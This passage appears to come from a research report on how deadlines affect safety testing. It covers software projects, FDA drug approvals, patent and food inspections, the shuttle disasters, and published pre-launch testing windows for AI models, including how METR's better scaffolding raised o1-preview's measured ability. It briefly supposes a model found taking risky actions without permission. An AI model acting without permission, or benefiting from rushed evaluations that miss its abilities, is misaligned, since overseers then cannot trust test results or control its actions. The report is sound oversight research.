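Most empirical studies in software engineering reported that people got more done under time pressure, while most planning models assume that a compressed schedule increases the total work. Both could be right, because a team may write code faster during a rush and then spend longer repairing it. The measured effect would then depend on when researchers stop tracking the work. Kuutila and colleagues describe one simulation in which schedule pressure could make a project finish earlier or later, because the rush also introduced errors.

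The models agree much more about quality. The review lists six that specify how a compressed schedule affects quality, and in all six it falls. But the modellers relied mostly on interviews and earlier literature, so this agreement reflects what practitioners and researchers believe rather than six separate measurements.

The common view that a moderate amount of pressure is best goes back to the Yerkes-Dodson law in psychology, which holds that performance rises with arousal up to a point and then falls. In software engineering, the usual reference is a 2009 study by Nan and Harter of projects at one company. Mäntylä and colleagues summarise it as showing that medium time pressure gave the highest productivity, but Salman and Turhan list it as finding no significant effect of schedule pressure. Nan and Harter looked at pressure on budgets as well as schedules, so later writers may have turned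 a finding about money into one about time. The study measured effort and how long projects took, so it does not show how short a test can be before it starts to miss serious defects.

Mäntylä and colleagues describe how the Firefox web browser project changed its testing after moving to rapid releases, which made its deadlines much more frequent. The project narrowed its regression tests, which check that new code hasn't broken something that used to work. It also hired contractors and relied less on its larger community of volunteer testers. Kuutila and colleagues cite a case study in which rapid releases pushed testing closer to the deadline.

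None of this proves that more defects reached users. Each rapid release contains fewer changes, so a narrower test may be enough, and a feature that isn't ready can wait a few weeks for the next release. But the project replaced a large and varied group of testers with a smaller one, and the jEdit results suggest that a smaller group will miss more defects.

Frequent releases might help AI safety in one respect, because missing a launch date matters less when another is coming soon. But testers can't safely check only the behaviour that a small update to a language model was meant to change, because further training can alter its behaviour in other areas too. In contrast, a programmer who changes how a browser handles bookmarks can concentrate on testing bookmarks.

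### Skipped checks and overruled objections

Kuutila and colleagues also review evidence on how software teams save time. In one set of interviews, developers under pressure worked harder but began to skip code reviews, documentation and unit tests, which check individual pieces of a program. Interviewees in another study also said they did less unit testing. They thought programming in pairs might help, because a partner makes it harder to cut corners.

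In one survey, software designers most often cited lack of time or budget as their reason for not recording why they made a decision. Poor records would be particularly harmful in safety testing, because people outside the team can't judge a test that found no problems without knowing how thoroughly the team looked.

The first set of interviews also suggested that organisations under constant pressure neglect their tools and processes, and so become less able to produce software later. An AI developer that goes straight from one launch to the next could have the same problem. Its evaluators would have no time to build harder tests, and would test each new model with benchmarks designed for an older one.

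Time pressure can also change how managers respond to warnings. Researchers spent 19 months observing an internet start-up that grew from four students into a company worth $125 million and then went bankrupt. Its managers created a sense of emergency to speed up decisions. This helped the company grow at first, but later the people in charge ignored valid objections because deciding quickly had become more important than deciding correctly.

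The story shows people disregarding problems they knew about. It doesn't establish that haste caused the bankruptcy, and it covers only one company in an unusually frantic industry.

In an experiment covered by the review, people under time pressure were more willing to report bad news and more likely to feel responsible for doing so. If the same is true of AI evaluators, the decision-makers may be a weaker point than the testers. But in another study, software engineers' time estimates had turned into guesses about what managers and customers wanted to hear, so the bad news was already missing when the schedule was set.

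It is hard to tell from accounts like these how often companies release software with a serious defect because of a deadline, since interviews depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. A company's own list of open defects would show what it knew on release day, but the company may have left some unfixed because they were trivial or the fix was risky. A count of open defects could therefore overstate how many were waived because of a deadline.

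### Do late fixes really cost more?

Software engineers often argue that testing early saves money. They reason that a mistake in the requirements takes a moment to correct on paper, but may affect hundreds of lines of code by the time somebody finds it in the finished product. Textbooks and talks often say the later fix costs 100 times as much.

Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced the history of the claim that defects cost more to fix the later they are found. It dates from 1976, when programmers still used punch cards, and spread through Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. Boehm drew on data from large systems at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies. On his chart, the cost of a fix rises about 100-fold for large projects before the software reaches its users, and much less for small ones.

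Nearly every later reference led back to Boehm's work. Menzies and colleagues found only nine sources with evidence from real projects, and the data behind many of them were no longer available. One widely copied type of table lists nine "studies" of how costs rise, but only one uses actual project data. Four are made-up examples, and another is a pen-and-paper exercise.

Some less famous evidence had pointed the other way. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, certain non-critical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late in the project. On a million-line missile defence system, design changes took about twice as much effort as code or test changes.

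Menzies and colleagues then ran their own test on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged when they introduced each defect, when they removed it, and how long the work took. The researchers divided the time spent on each review or test by the number of defects it removed, and compared early removals with late ones. These are some of the median times:

| Where the defect arose | Early removal | Late removal | Ratio |
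|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 8 minutes, requirements review | 24 minutes, unit test | 3.0 |
| Requirements | 13 minutes, requirements review | 24 minutes, system test | 1.8 |
| Design | 11 minutes, design review | 14 minutes, acceptance test | 1.3 |
| Coding | 10 minutes, code review | 16 minutes, acceptance test | 1.6 |

Only planning defects showed a statistically significant increase in fix time, and that increase was far below 100-fold. The slowest fixes did not show an increase of that size either. For requirements defects, the 90th percentile of fix time rose threefold, from 42 minutes in the first review to 126 minutes in system testing.

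These results are strong evidence against a universal law, but the sample leaves out the cases where late fixes are most likely to be expensive. The records stop before delivery, so they contain no defects that users found. Most of the projects were small, with a median of six people working for about 60 days. All used the Team Software Process, which is built around careful planning and frequent reviews, and two of the four researchers worked for the institute that developed it. About a quarter of the fixes changed only documentation.

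Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies reported steep increases well before delivery, so a similar effect should have appeared in their data too. This is a fair answer to the usual claim, but it doesn't cover what happens after release. One of the nine older sources, a 1995 report on repairs at Nortel, found that patching software in the field cost far more than fixing it during system testing.

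The result of the release-date formula in the previous section depends on the size of this difference. In its first example, a late fix cost ten units more than an early one, and the cheapest policy was to test for 23 days. If a late fix cost only half a unit more, which would be close to the ratios that Menzies and colleagues found, the first day of testing would save about 5 units and cost 10. The cheapest policy would then be to release the product without testing it. When late repairs are cheap, a company that tests only to save on repairs has little reason to delay its launch. The case for waiting then rests on the harm that a defect could do before anyone fixes it.

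### Late fixes to an AI model

Some problems with an AI model are as easy to fix late as most of the defects in those 171 projects. A developer that finds a gap in a filter or a badly worded instruction can often correct it in an afternoon. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, every user gets the new version at once, which was not possible for the programmers Boehm studied.

Problems in the model itself are harder to fix. Retraining may introduce new problems, so testers have to repeat much of their work, and the figures from Menzies and colleagues give little reason to think this would be easy.

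Some mistakes can't be repaired after release. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone who has downloaded them can keep using the old version after the developer releases a fix. Menzies and colleagues measured repairs in minutes of programmers' work, which is a reasonable way to compare them but leaves out harm that a repair can't undo.

How early testers find a problem may also affect what the company does about it. If they discover during training that a model takes risky actions without permission, the company can change the rest of the training. Four days before launch, changing the training would mean missing the launch date, so publishing a warning starts to look more attractive. A longer testing window with the same end date helps only if testers use the extra time to report serious problems early. Otherwise, they may find more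 problems but still leave the company no time to retrain the model.

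## Drug approvals, inspections and space launches under deadline

Regulators and inspectors in other fields have worked to deadlines for decades, so researchers can see what happened to the things that were approved. The deadline that Congress imposed on American drug reviews in 1992 is the closest thing to a natural experiment. Studies of patent examiners and food inspectors isolate the effect of time pressure better, though with less at stake. The inquiries into the loss of two space shuttles provide some of the fullest records of what organisations do about faults they already know of.

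### A clock for new drugs

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before a company can sell it in the United States. The company runs the clinical trials, often over many years, and submits the results. FDA staff check the data, decide whether the drug is safe and effective enough to sell, and settle the dosing information and warnings for doctors on its label. Until 1992 they had no deadline, and patient groups and drug companies complained that they took too long.

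Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies paid fees that the FDA would use to hire more reviewers, in exchange for faster reviews. *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* (Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues, 2007) describes the "review clock" that the law introduced, which starts when a company submits its application. By 1997, the FDA had to act on 90% of standard applications within 12 months. For priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement on existing treatments, it had six months. When Congress renewed the law in 1997, it phased in a 10-month goal for standard drugs. If the agency missed its goals, it risked losing the fees that paid many of its reviewers.

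Because an application either met the twelve-month goal or missed it, approving a drug in month 13 looked no better in the statistics than approving it in month 20. Reviewers therefore had a strong reason to finish just before the deadline and much less reason to hurry just after it. The law didn't require them to approve anything, since rejecting an application also met the goal.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, checked whether approvals really did pile up, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of the review, they estimated the hazard of approval, which is the chance that the FDA approves a drug in that month if it hasn't done so already. These are their estimates for standard drugs, relative to a common baseline:

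| Rules in force | Month 10 | Month 12 | Month 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 12-month deadline | 0.4 | 11.7 | 1.5 |
| 10-month deadline | 7.8 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

The peak in approvals came in month 12 when the deadline was there, and moved to month 10 when Congress moved the deadline. The rise in month 10 compared with the earlier rules was statistically significant, but the fall after it was not. The pattern was even clearer for priority drugs. Their approval hazard in month six, when their deadline fell, was eight times as high as in month four and nearly twelve times as high as in month eight. Before the law, it had been lower in month six than in either of those months.

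The deadline very likely caused this, but reviewers could have changed when they made decisions without making worse ones.

### Safety problems after late approvals

According to KFF Health News's *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn studied 313 drugs approved between 1993 and 2004 for *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008). The FDA approved 97 of them in the last two months before the deadline. Of those 97, 14 (14%) later left the market for safety reasons or received a black-box warning, the most serious kind the FDA puts on a label. Only 7 of the other 216 (3%) did.

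The FDA said its records of approval dates differed from Carpenter's. Janet Woodcock, its director of drug evaluation, called the deadlines "guidelines" and said the agency wouldn't approve a drug before it was ready. According to KFF Health News, another official had authorised managers earlier in 2008 to miss a deadline if necessary. This suggests that the agency was willing to be flexible by then, but that managers had not previously felt free to miss deadlines.

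Carpenter corrected the figures that July. He admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA had missed many of them too. KFF Health News's *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks* reports that 15% of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline had a serious problem, compared with 5% of the 226 others. That made a serious problem about three times as likely, down from more than four times before the correction.

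Those percentages correspond to roughly 13 and 11 drugs. The difference is statistically significant, but it would not be if three of the 13 turned out to have been approved outside the two-month window.

The 2012 paper used 337 drugs and accounted for the disease each drug treated, how many drugs for it already existed, whether the drug had priority, the company's experience and the year. The table shows odds ratios from both studies, with 95% confidence intervals. An odds ratio of 1 means approval near the deadline made no difference. The 2008 figures predate the correction, and the 2012 intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

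| Later event | 2008 study | 2012 study |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 (1.3 to 27.8) | 6.9 (1.5 to 32) |
| New black-box warning | 4.4 (1.2 to 20.5) | 3.3 (1.2 to 8.7) |
| A dosage form discontinued | 3.3 (1.5 to 7.5) | 1.5 (0.8 to 2.9) |

The intervals for withdrawals are so wide that the data are consistent with either a modest increase or a very large one. The link with discontinued dosage forms, which had the tightest interval in 2008, was no longer significant in 2012. Drugs approved near the deadline also had about 1.7 times as many safety alerts.

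FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed this paper too. In *Time Enough for Safety*, they said it contained clear data errors and did not account for other obvious differences between the drugs that could explain the result. After correcting both problems, they found no robust or significant link. A larger FDA team then looked for anything in a drug's application that might predict its later withdrawal or a new boxed warning. Their study, *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017), covered more than 200 drugs, of which 11 were withdrawn and 30 received new boxed warnings. RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, reported that closeness to the deadline predicted neither outcome.

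The FDA had an interest in that answer, but this doesn't make the analysis wrong. The analysis also used a different sample. It began with drugs submitted in November 1997, so it left out the first five years of deadlines, when the agency was still getting used to them. With so few bad outcomes, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Other evidence tends to support Carpenter. In one analysis of new drugs and biologics, those approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events (95% interval 1.2 to 3.1). On balance, approval near a deadline is probably linked to later safety problems, though less strongly than the first headlines suggested.

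### Hard cases take longer

A link between approval just before a deadline and later safety problems doesn't show that the deadline caused the problems. A drug with worrying trial results takes longer to review, so risky drugs would tend to be approved late even without a deadline. If that explains the link, giving reviewers another two months would only delay the same problems.

Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2007 that drugs approved just before the deadline had a substantially different record from those approved afterwards and from those approved very early. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the drugs approved after the deadline should have the worst record, because their reviews took longest, but the pattern doesn't look like a steady rise in risk with the length of the review. The comparison is imperfect because the FDA may have held some drugs past the deadline to get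 more evidence. But if that evidence made them safer, that would support taking more time.

The statistical controls don't fully account for how hard a drug is to review. Two drugs can treat the same disease and have the same priority, while one has an odd liver result that reviewers argue about until the last week. The data don't record how worried the reviewers were. In the analysis that found the 1.9-fold rate, drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of later safety events, the opposite of what would be expected if short reviews were simply bad reviews. Easy drugs evidently go through quickly, and some of the excess near the deadline probably comes from the hard drugs that remain.

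The reviewers' accounts do suggest that they were rushed. In a 2003 survey by the inspector general of the FDA's parent department, cited by Carpenter and colleagues, staff said they had too little time to review and debate applications. The inspector general's office worried that deadlines made it harder to consult outside advisers and encouraged staff to rush the labels, which come last in the review. Drugs reviewed under the deadline rules were less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. Drugs approved near a deadline also seemed less likely to go before a committee than other drugs, but that difference was statistically significant in only one of two models.

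If the harm comes from the label, reviewers may have found the danger but not warned of it clearly enough. A black-box warning added three years later would then partly reflect an original warning that was too weak. The equivalent in AI testing is finding a problem but understating it. The drug data can't distinguish an understated risk from a missed one, because both lead to a late warning.

Carpenter said in 2008 that nobody could show, for any single drug, that two more months would have made the difference. These studies also do not count the patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner. The 2012 paper accepts that deadlines may have done more good than harm overall.

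The argument has started again over a much faster scheme, the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, a pilot programme the FDA launched in 2025 that aims to review selected drugs in one or two months. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (2026), a consumer group, opposes the programme, partly because it considers the timeline dangerous. It will take a while to find out whether the timeline is dangerous, because among new drugs that have a safety event, the median time from approval to the first one is about four years.

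FDA deadlines are an imperfect comparison for AI testing. An FDA deadline shortens the time for reading evidence that a company has spent years gathering, whereas a short testing window for an AI model also limits how much evidence there is to read. A similar deadline might therefore do more harm in AI. The FDA also added reviewers when it introduced deadlines, and it could refuse approval, which an external evaluator of an AI model usually can't. A minimum testing period for AI would also differ from the FDA's deadline because it would set the earliest date for a decision rather than the latest.

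### December, month-ends and holidays

Some deadlines exist only because people like to finish things before a break. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied drug approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. They knew of no regulator with a calendar-year quota, and the FDA's financial year ends in September. Yet December accounted for 15% of American approvals and 21% of those elsewhere, compared with about 8% for an average month.

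Approvals also rose at the end of each month. They rose in the United States in the week before Thanksgiving and in the Asian countries in the week before Lunar New Year, but there was no rise before either holiday in countries that don't celebrate it. This is good evidence that regulators were trying to finish pending work before these dates.

Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. The American estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly zero to 51%, while the European one is more precise, at about 6% to 32%. Becker's Hospital Review reported a much larger difference in *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects*, which said that December approvals had twice as many adverse effects.

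Cohen and colleagues tested more directly than earlier studies could whether December drugs were simply harder cases. Drugs approved in December were no more novel in chemistry or mechanism, and their reviews had not been unusually long. The excess in adverse reports was larger in years when December was especially busy. A one-standard-deviation rise in December's share of the year's approvals was associated with about 10% more adverse reports per December drug in the United States.

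The researchers also checked whether companies timed their riskiest applications for when reviewers were busiest. They calculated when each review was due for American drugs approved after 1998. Drugs due in December had no more adverse reports than others, which is evidence against such timing.

But the same result casts a little doubt on the main finding. If December reviews are careless, drugs due in December should turn out at least slightly worse. Perhaps too few of those drugs were actually approved that month for the effect to show. Otherwise, the kinds of drugs that regulators chose to finish in December may explain part of the excess.

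The paper also estimates that the effect accounts for 1,400 deaths a year, or as many as 9,000 under other assumptions. About 77 drugs a year won approval in December in the United States and Europe, and a typical drug has about 1,200 adverse reports, so an extra 20% comes to about 18,500 reports. The paper's lower figure assumes that 7.6% of these involve a death, as in American reports. These estimates deserve little weight, because a report records a suspicion that a drug was involved and doesn't establish that the drug killed anyone.

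A regulator could clear its pending applications just as well by rejecting them all. Cohen and colleagues think regulators lean towards approval because people judge them by the number of drugs they approve. A rejection brings complaints immediately, while a bad approval may go unnoticed for years.

### Patent examiners with less time

A fairer test of time pressure would give the same reviewer less time for reasons unrelated to the case. The US Patent Office does something close to this. It sets an examiner's hours per application by technology and pay grade, and each promotion cuts those hours by roughly 10 to 15% while the applications stay much the same.

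In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed individual patent examiners as promotions reduced the time they had for each application. With less time, examiners searched less for earlier inventions, made fewer of the rejections that take the most work, and granted more patents. The estimates imply that if every examiner had as much time as a junior one, the share of applications granted would fall by nearly a fifth.

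More grants could mean that experienced examiners had become better at recognising good inventions. Frakes and Wasserman checked this by looking at inventions whose owners had also applied for patents in Europe and Japan. The extra patents did worse there, which suggests that many should not have been granted in the United States. Promotion also changes things other than the time examiners have, such as how closely a supervisor checks their work. But the study followed the same examiners through several promotions, which rules out the simplest explanation, that lenient people get promoted.

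American law entitles an applicant to a patent unless the examiner can show a reason to refuse, so an examiner who runs out of time has to grant it, even if a valid reason exists. More generally, time pressure should favour the default outcome, which is usually to launch when an AI model has an announced launch date.

### Food inspectors near the end of the day

In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2020) studied about 12,000 food-safety inspections in Alaska, Illinois and New Jersey. They compared inspections by the same inspectors at different points in the working day, accounting for the kind of business and its history.

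Inspectors cited 3.7% fewer violations for each hour they had already spent inspecting that day, or about 14% fewer after four hours. This looks like tiredness. Separately, they cited about 5% fewer violations when an inspection might run past their usual finishing time. This second effect is closer to that of a deadline, and it is small.

The hard-case objection has little force here, because a restaurant's cleanliness presumably doesn't depend on whether the inspector wants to go home. But the study counts only what inspectors wrote down. Some may have looked less carefully near the end of the day, while others may have noticed a problem, such as a cracked tile, and let it go. If many inspectors let problems go, even this well-designed study is partly measuring waivers.

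### How Challenger's faults became acceptable

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The Rogers Commission, a panel appointed by President Reagan, traced the accident to a joint in one of the two solid-fuel booster rockets. The joint's two rubber O-rings failed to keep hot gas from escaping.

NASA had known about the problem with the joint since 1981, when its engineers first found erosion of an O-ring after the shuttle's second flight. The design allowed for no erosion, but the shuttle had come back safely, so NASA and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, began working out how much was tolerable. At one point they counted erosion a third of the way through a ring as leaving a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, thought this absurd. The rings were never meant to erode,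 so any erosion meant that something was wrong and that there was no safety margin.

In December 1982 NASA stopped counting the second O-ring in the shuttle's booster joint as a reliable backup and moved the joint into its most serious category, in which one failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup for such parts, so officials signed a waiver in March 1983 and the flights continued. During a flight in April 1985, a primary seal in another of the booster's joints burned through. NASA then imposed a launch constraint, which should have held up each flight until someone resolved the problem. The booster manager at NASA's Marshall centre waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials who approved Challenger's launch told the Commission that they hadn't known about the constraint or the waivers.

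On the evening before the Challenger launch, with a freezing night forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F, the joint temperature on the coldest previous launch. NASA's managers at Marshall objected strongly. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk privately, then overruled their engineers and recommended launching. The Rogers Commission concluded that they had done so to accommodate a major customer.

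Normally a contractor had to convince NASA that its hardware was ready to fly. The engineer Roger Boisjoly and others testified that on the night before the Challenger launch, the engineers instead had to prove that the hardware would fail. They couldn't, because nobody had flown a shuttle in such cold. Under the usual burden of proof, that lack of data would have been a good reason not to launch.

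The short notice also weakened the engineers' evidence. They had a few hours to prepare their charts, and the discussion compared temperatures only among flights with damaged O-rings. Both warm and cold flights had damage, so the pattern wasn't obvious. The Commission later included the flights without damage and found that all four launches with joints below 65°F had shown damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. NASA and Thiokol already had those figures, and with another day someone might have plotted them.

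The Rogers Commission documented considerable schedule pressure. NASA had flown nine missions in 1985 and was aiming for 24 a year by 1990. It was short of spare parts and took them from one shuttle to fly another, and crews were getting less simulator time. Challenger's launch had already slipped several times. But the Commission found no outside intervention in the decision to launch, despite rumours that the White House wanted the shuttle launched in time for a presidential speech.

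After years of studying the records, the sociologist Diane Vaughan came to doubt that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes a "normalization of deviance", in which each small departure from the design becomes the standard for judging the next. Schedule pressure was part of the background, but most of the decisions that made erosion acceptable were made well before the final evening. On her account, postponing one launch might have saved that crew without changing how NASA thought about the joint, and the same argument could have recurred before the next cold-weather launch.

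### Columbia and the burden of proof

The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing seven people, as many as had died on Challenger. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank during launch and punched a hole in the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that much of the history behind the accident resembled Challenger's.

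The shuttle's specifications required that nothing come off the tank and hit the orbiter, but foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 missions for which there were usable pictures. Most of the damage was small dents, and NASA gradually began to treat the foam loss as a maintenance problem that added repair time between flights. In October 2002 a large piece from the same part of the tank hit one of the boosters. Managers chose not to classify this as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required them to resolve it before flying again. They ordered a study instead, and its due date slipped until after Columbia's mission.

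While Columbia was in orbit, engineers who had seen film of the foam strike asked for pictures of the wing. Managers wanted to know whether there was a firm requirement for them. The engineers needed the pictures to show that the damage was serious, but to get them they first had to show that it might be. The Board wrote that operations must be proved safe, and that "NASA inverted this burden of proof."

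The schedule pressure on NASA is also well documented. Its leaders had committed to launching a major section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to the date. Formally classifying the foam loss as a safety problem would have delayed flights. During Columbia's flight, the head of the mission management team worried about what the foam strike would mean for the next launch. She described the earlier justification for flying with foam loss as "lousy", but it had already allowed two more shuttles to fly.

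The Board didn't claim to know what managers would have decided without the February date. NASA had been accepting foam loss since the first shuttle flight, long before anyone set that date, but the date made it harder to reconsider that practice.

### Waivers that did no harm

Accident inquiries can demand memos, take testimony and reconstruct a decision hour by hour. But they begin with a disaster and work backwards, and a reader who knows that the O-ring failed will see every earlier memo about O-rings as a warning. Investigators seldom look as hard at memos about parts that never failed.

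When Columbia launched on its last flight, NASA's list contained 4,222 shuttle components in its most serious categories, and 3,233 of them had waivers. The shuttle had flown 113 times, counting that one, with two losses. Someone who knew only that a critical part was flying under a waiver would have known almost nothing about whether that flight was in danger. Most of the waivers may have been sensible, since some parts of a rocket can't have a backup.

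A shuttle's safe return didn't show that a waiver was sensible. If a flaw destroys one flight in 50, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row, as happened before the Challenger disaster, is still about 62%. NASA's managers treated those flights as evidence that the booster joint was good enough, but they would probably have seen the same record even if it wasn't.

To measure how often schedule pressure turns a known fault into a disaster, researchers would need records of every waiver, the pressure on each decision, and the outcome, including cases where nothing went wrong. They would also need records of the launches that somebody stopped. NASA did delay shuttles for safety reasons, sometimes repeatedly, but presidential commissions don't investigate delayed launches that go well.

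## How much time evaluators of AI models have had

For many AI models, the public doesn't know how long outside testers had before launch. For others, system cards and evaluators' reports give figures ranging from three working days to several months. These figures measure different things, so the time allowed for the same test can look generous or short depending on which one is quoted. For example, an evaluator might receive a model three weeks before launch, have access for two of those weeks, and work on it for only one.

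### Testing windows from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5

Most of the table below comes from Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which collects the published figures and quotes a system card or an evaluator's report for nearly every entry. Chen used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research, then spot-checked and corrected it. The figures for o1-preview and o1-mini come from OpenAI's *o1 System Card* of September 2024, and the 15 days for o3 comes from OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*. The figures for the UK institute and Apollo Research on Opus 4.6 come from Anthropic. The Claude Sonnet 4 entry comes from *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026). CAISI is the US government's AI testing centre, and SecureBio tests models for biological risks. A dash means these sources give no figure.

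| Model | Launch | Evaluator | First access before launch | Length of access or work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruiting began about 7 months before | — |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Outside groups | — | "A number of weeks" of access |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Red teamers | About 10 weeks | Early March to late June |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | METR | 15 days | 12 days of access |
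| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | METR | 9 days (17 for an early version) | 6 days of access (14 for the early version) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | — | About 1 week of work |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | — | 7 days of access |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | — | 15 days or 3 weeks of work |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Outside evaluators | — | 1 week of access |
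| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | 28 days | 3 weeks of work |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | UK institute | 7 days | Less than a week of access |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | METR | 15 days | 2 weeks of work |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | UK institute | 11 days | 8 days of testing |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | CAISI | — | 1 week, with at least 2–3 days of red teaming |
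| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | UK institute | — | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | CAISI | — | 1 week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Apollo Research | 12 days | — |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | — | 8 days |

The early entries in the table aren't comparable with the later ones, so the apparent drop from months to days may be misleading. For GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI reported how long it worked with a whole group of red teamers, but not how long any individual had access. The GPT-4o testers also saw several snapshots of the model and continued testing for more than a month after launch. The seven days listed for METR in 2025 are the time one organisation had with one version of a model.

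Testing times are easier to compare fairly when the evaluator and the company stay the same. At OpenAI, METR had six days with o1-preview, seven with GPT-4.5, about three weeks each with o3 and GPT-5, and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. At Anthropic, the UK institute had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5, eight days with Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6. METR's testing periods got longer after 2024 while the UK institute's stayed short, but five figures for METR and three for the UK institute are weak evidence of a trend.

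The dates also show how long companies had to respond to test results. METR stopped testing o1-preview three days before launch. It gave OpenAI preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before launch, and on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max five days before. Gaps that short leave little time to retrain a model. GPT-5 had one of the longest windows in the table, but nearly all of the extra time went into testing rather than into the gap between testing and launch.

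Chen warns that many models had outside testing of unpublished length, so the list may not represent the industry. The direction of any bias is unclear, because companies have a reason to publish long windows and omit short ones, while evaluators have a reason to publish short windows that explain weak results. The list also stops at GPT-5.5, so it doesn't show whether the testers of GPT-6 Astra, the Claude Fable and Mythos models or Gemini 4 had more time. Embedded evaluation will make such lists harder to interpret, because the evaluators' time inside the company isn't tied to a single launch.

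Tests can be short even without a launch deadline. In June 2025, METR published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, conducted without the companies' involvement. No one had set a deadline, but METR spent only about one working day on elicitation for each model, less than it had spent on some earlier ones. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its list of *Evaluation reports*, and its staff have other work. Some of the short testing periods in the table may therefore reflect how much time the evaluator had available as well as how much the developer offered.

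### o1-preview before and after better elicitation

METR's evaluation of o1-preview is the best available example of how a little more effort can change a result. o1-preview was the first model OpenAI released that was trained to reason at length before answering. METR tested it as an agent, giving it tools and a set of multi-step tasks to complete in virtual environments.

With a simple scaffold, o1-preview did worse than models that were already public. It wrote sensible plans and was good at producing code in one step, but it struggled to use its tools and respond to the results. METR then adapted the scaffold, for example by having the agent choose among several options at each step. With these changes, o1-preview did about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model on these tasks. The same changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models, so the improvement was largely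 specific to o1-preview.

If METR had stopped after its first attempt, it would have reported that o1-preview was weaker than its rivals. Instead it reported that the model was roughly equal to them, and that it could not confidently put an upper limit on the model's abilities. A small amount of work had already raised the score a lot, and METR thought that only a small proportion of the remaining failures reflected fundamental limits of the model. It expected that more computing at the time of use, or a little further training, would bring out more ability.

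This comes close to a controlled comparison, because the evaluator, the model and the tasks stayed the same while the amount of elicitation changed. The score was still rising when the work stopped. The comparison can't show how much further it would have risen in another month, and the first changes to a bad set-up probably bring larger gains than later ones.

There is also no sign that a higher score would have changed OpenAI's decision to release o1-preview. The company's Safety Advisory Group rated the model a low risk for autonomy and a medium risk overall, and OpenAI's rules allowed the release of models with those ratings. METR's improved result put o1-preview level with a model that was already publicly available.

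The speed of METR's connection to o1-preview, as well as the time available, limited its testing. The model made real progress on two of seven AI research tasks, somewhat behind the best public model, but METR called that comparison imprecise because of the connection speed. A slow connection reduces how much testing evaluators can do in the time they have.

### The Financial Times report and o3

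In April 2025, shortly before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time some staff and outside groups had for safety testing from months to "days". One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers had found some dangerous abilities only two months into the work. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and so needed less time.

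METR described its work on o3 and o4-mini as taking "only three weeks", while OpenAI said it had spanned 15 days. These may be the same period, since three weeks contain 15 working days. Either way, the newspaper's "days" wasn't true of everyone who tested o3. It could still be right about other testers, because OpenAI used several groups and may not have given them all the same access.

The remark about GPT-4 is more troubling, because almost none of the evaluators in the table had two months. If abilities that matter take that long to find, most of these testing periods would be too short to find them. But the remark is one anonymous person's recollection, and it leaves out what the abilities were and why they took so long to find. The testers might have needed two months to learn how to get the best out of an unfamiliar kind of model. They might also have received a more capable snapshot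 partway through, with abilities the earlier one lacked. Evaluators in 2025 began with prompts, tools and experience that the GPT-4 testers had to develop as they went.

OpenAI's reply is reasonable for fixed sets of tests, which can be run faster without losing anything. But METR's o1-preview result improved because people noticed how the new model failed and changed the set-up to suit it. Running the benchmark faster with the old scaffold would still have given the wrong result.

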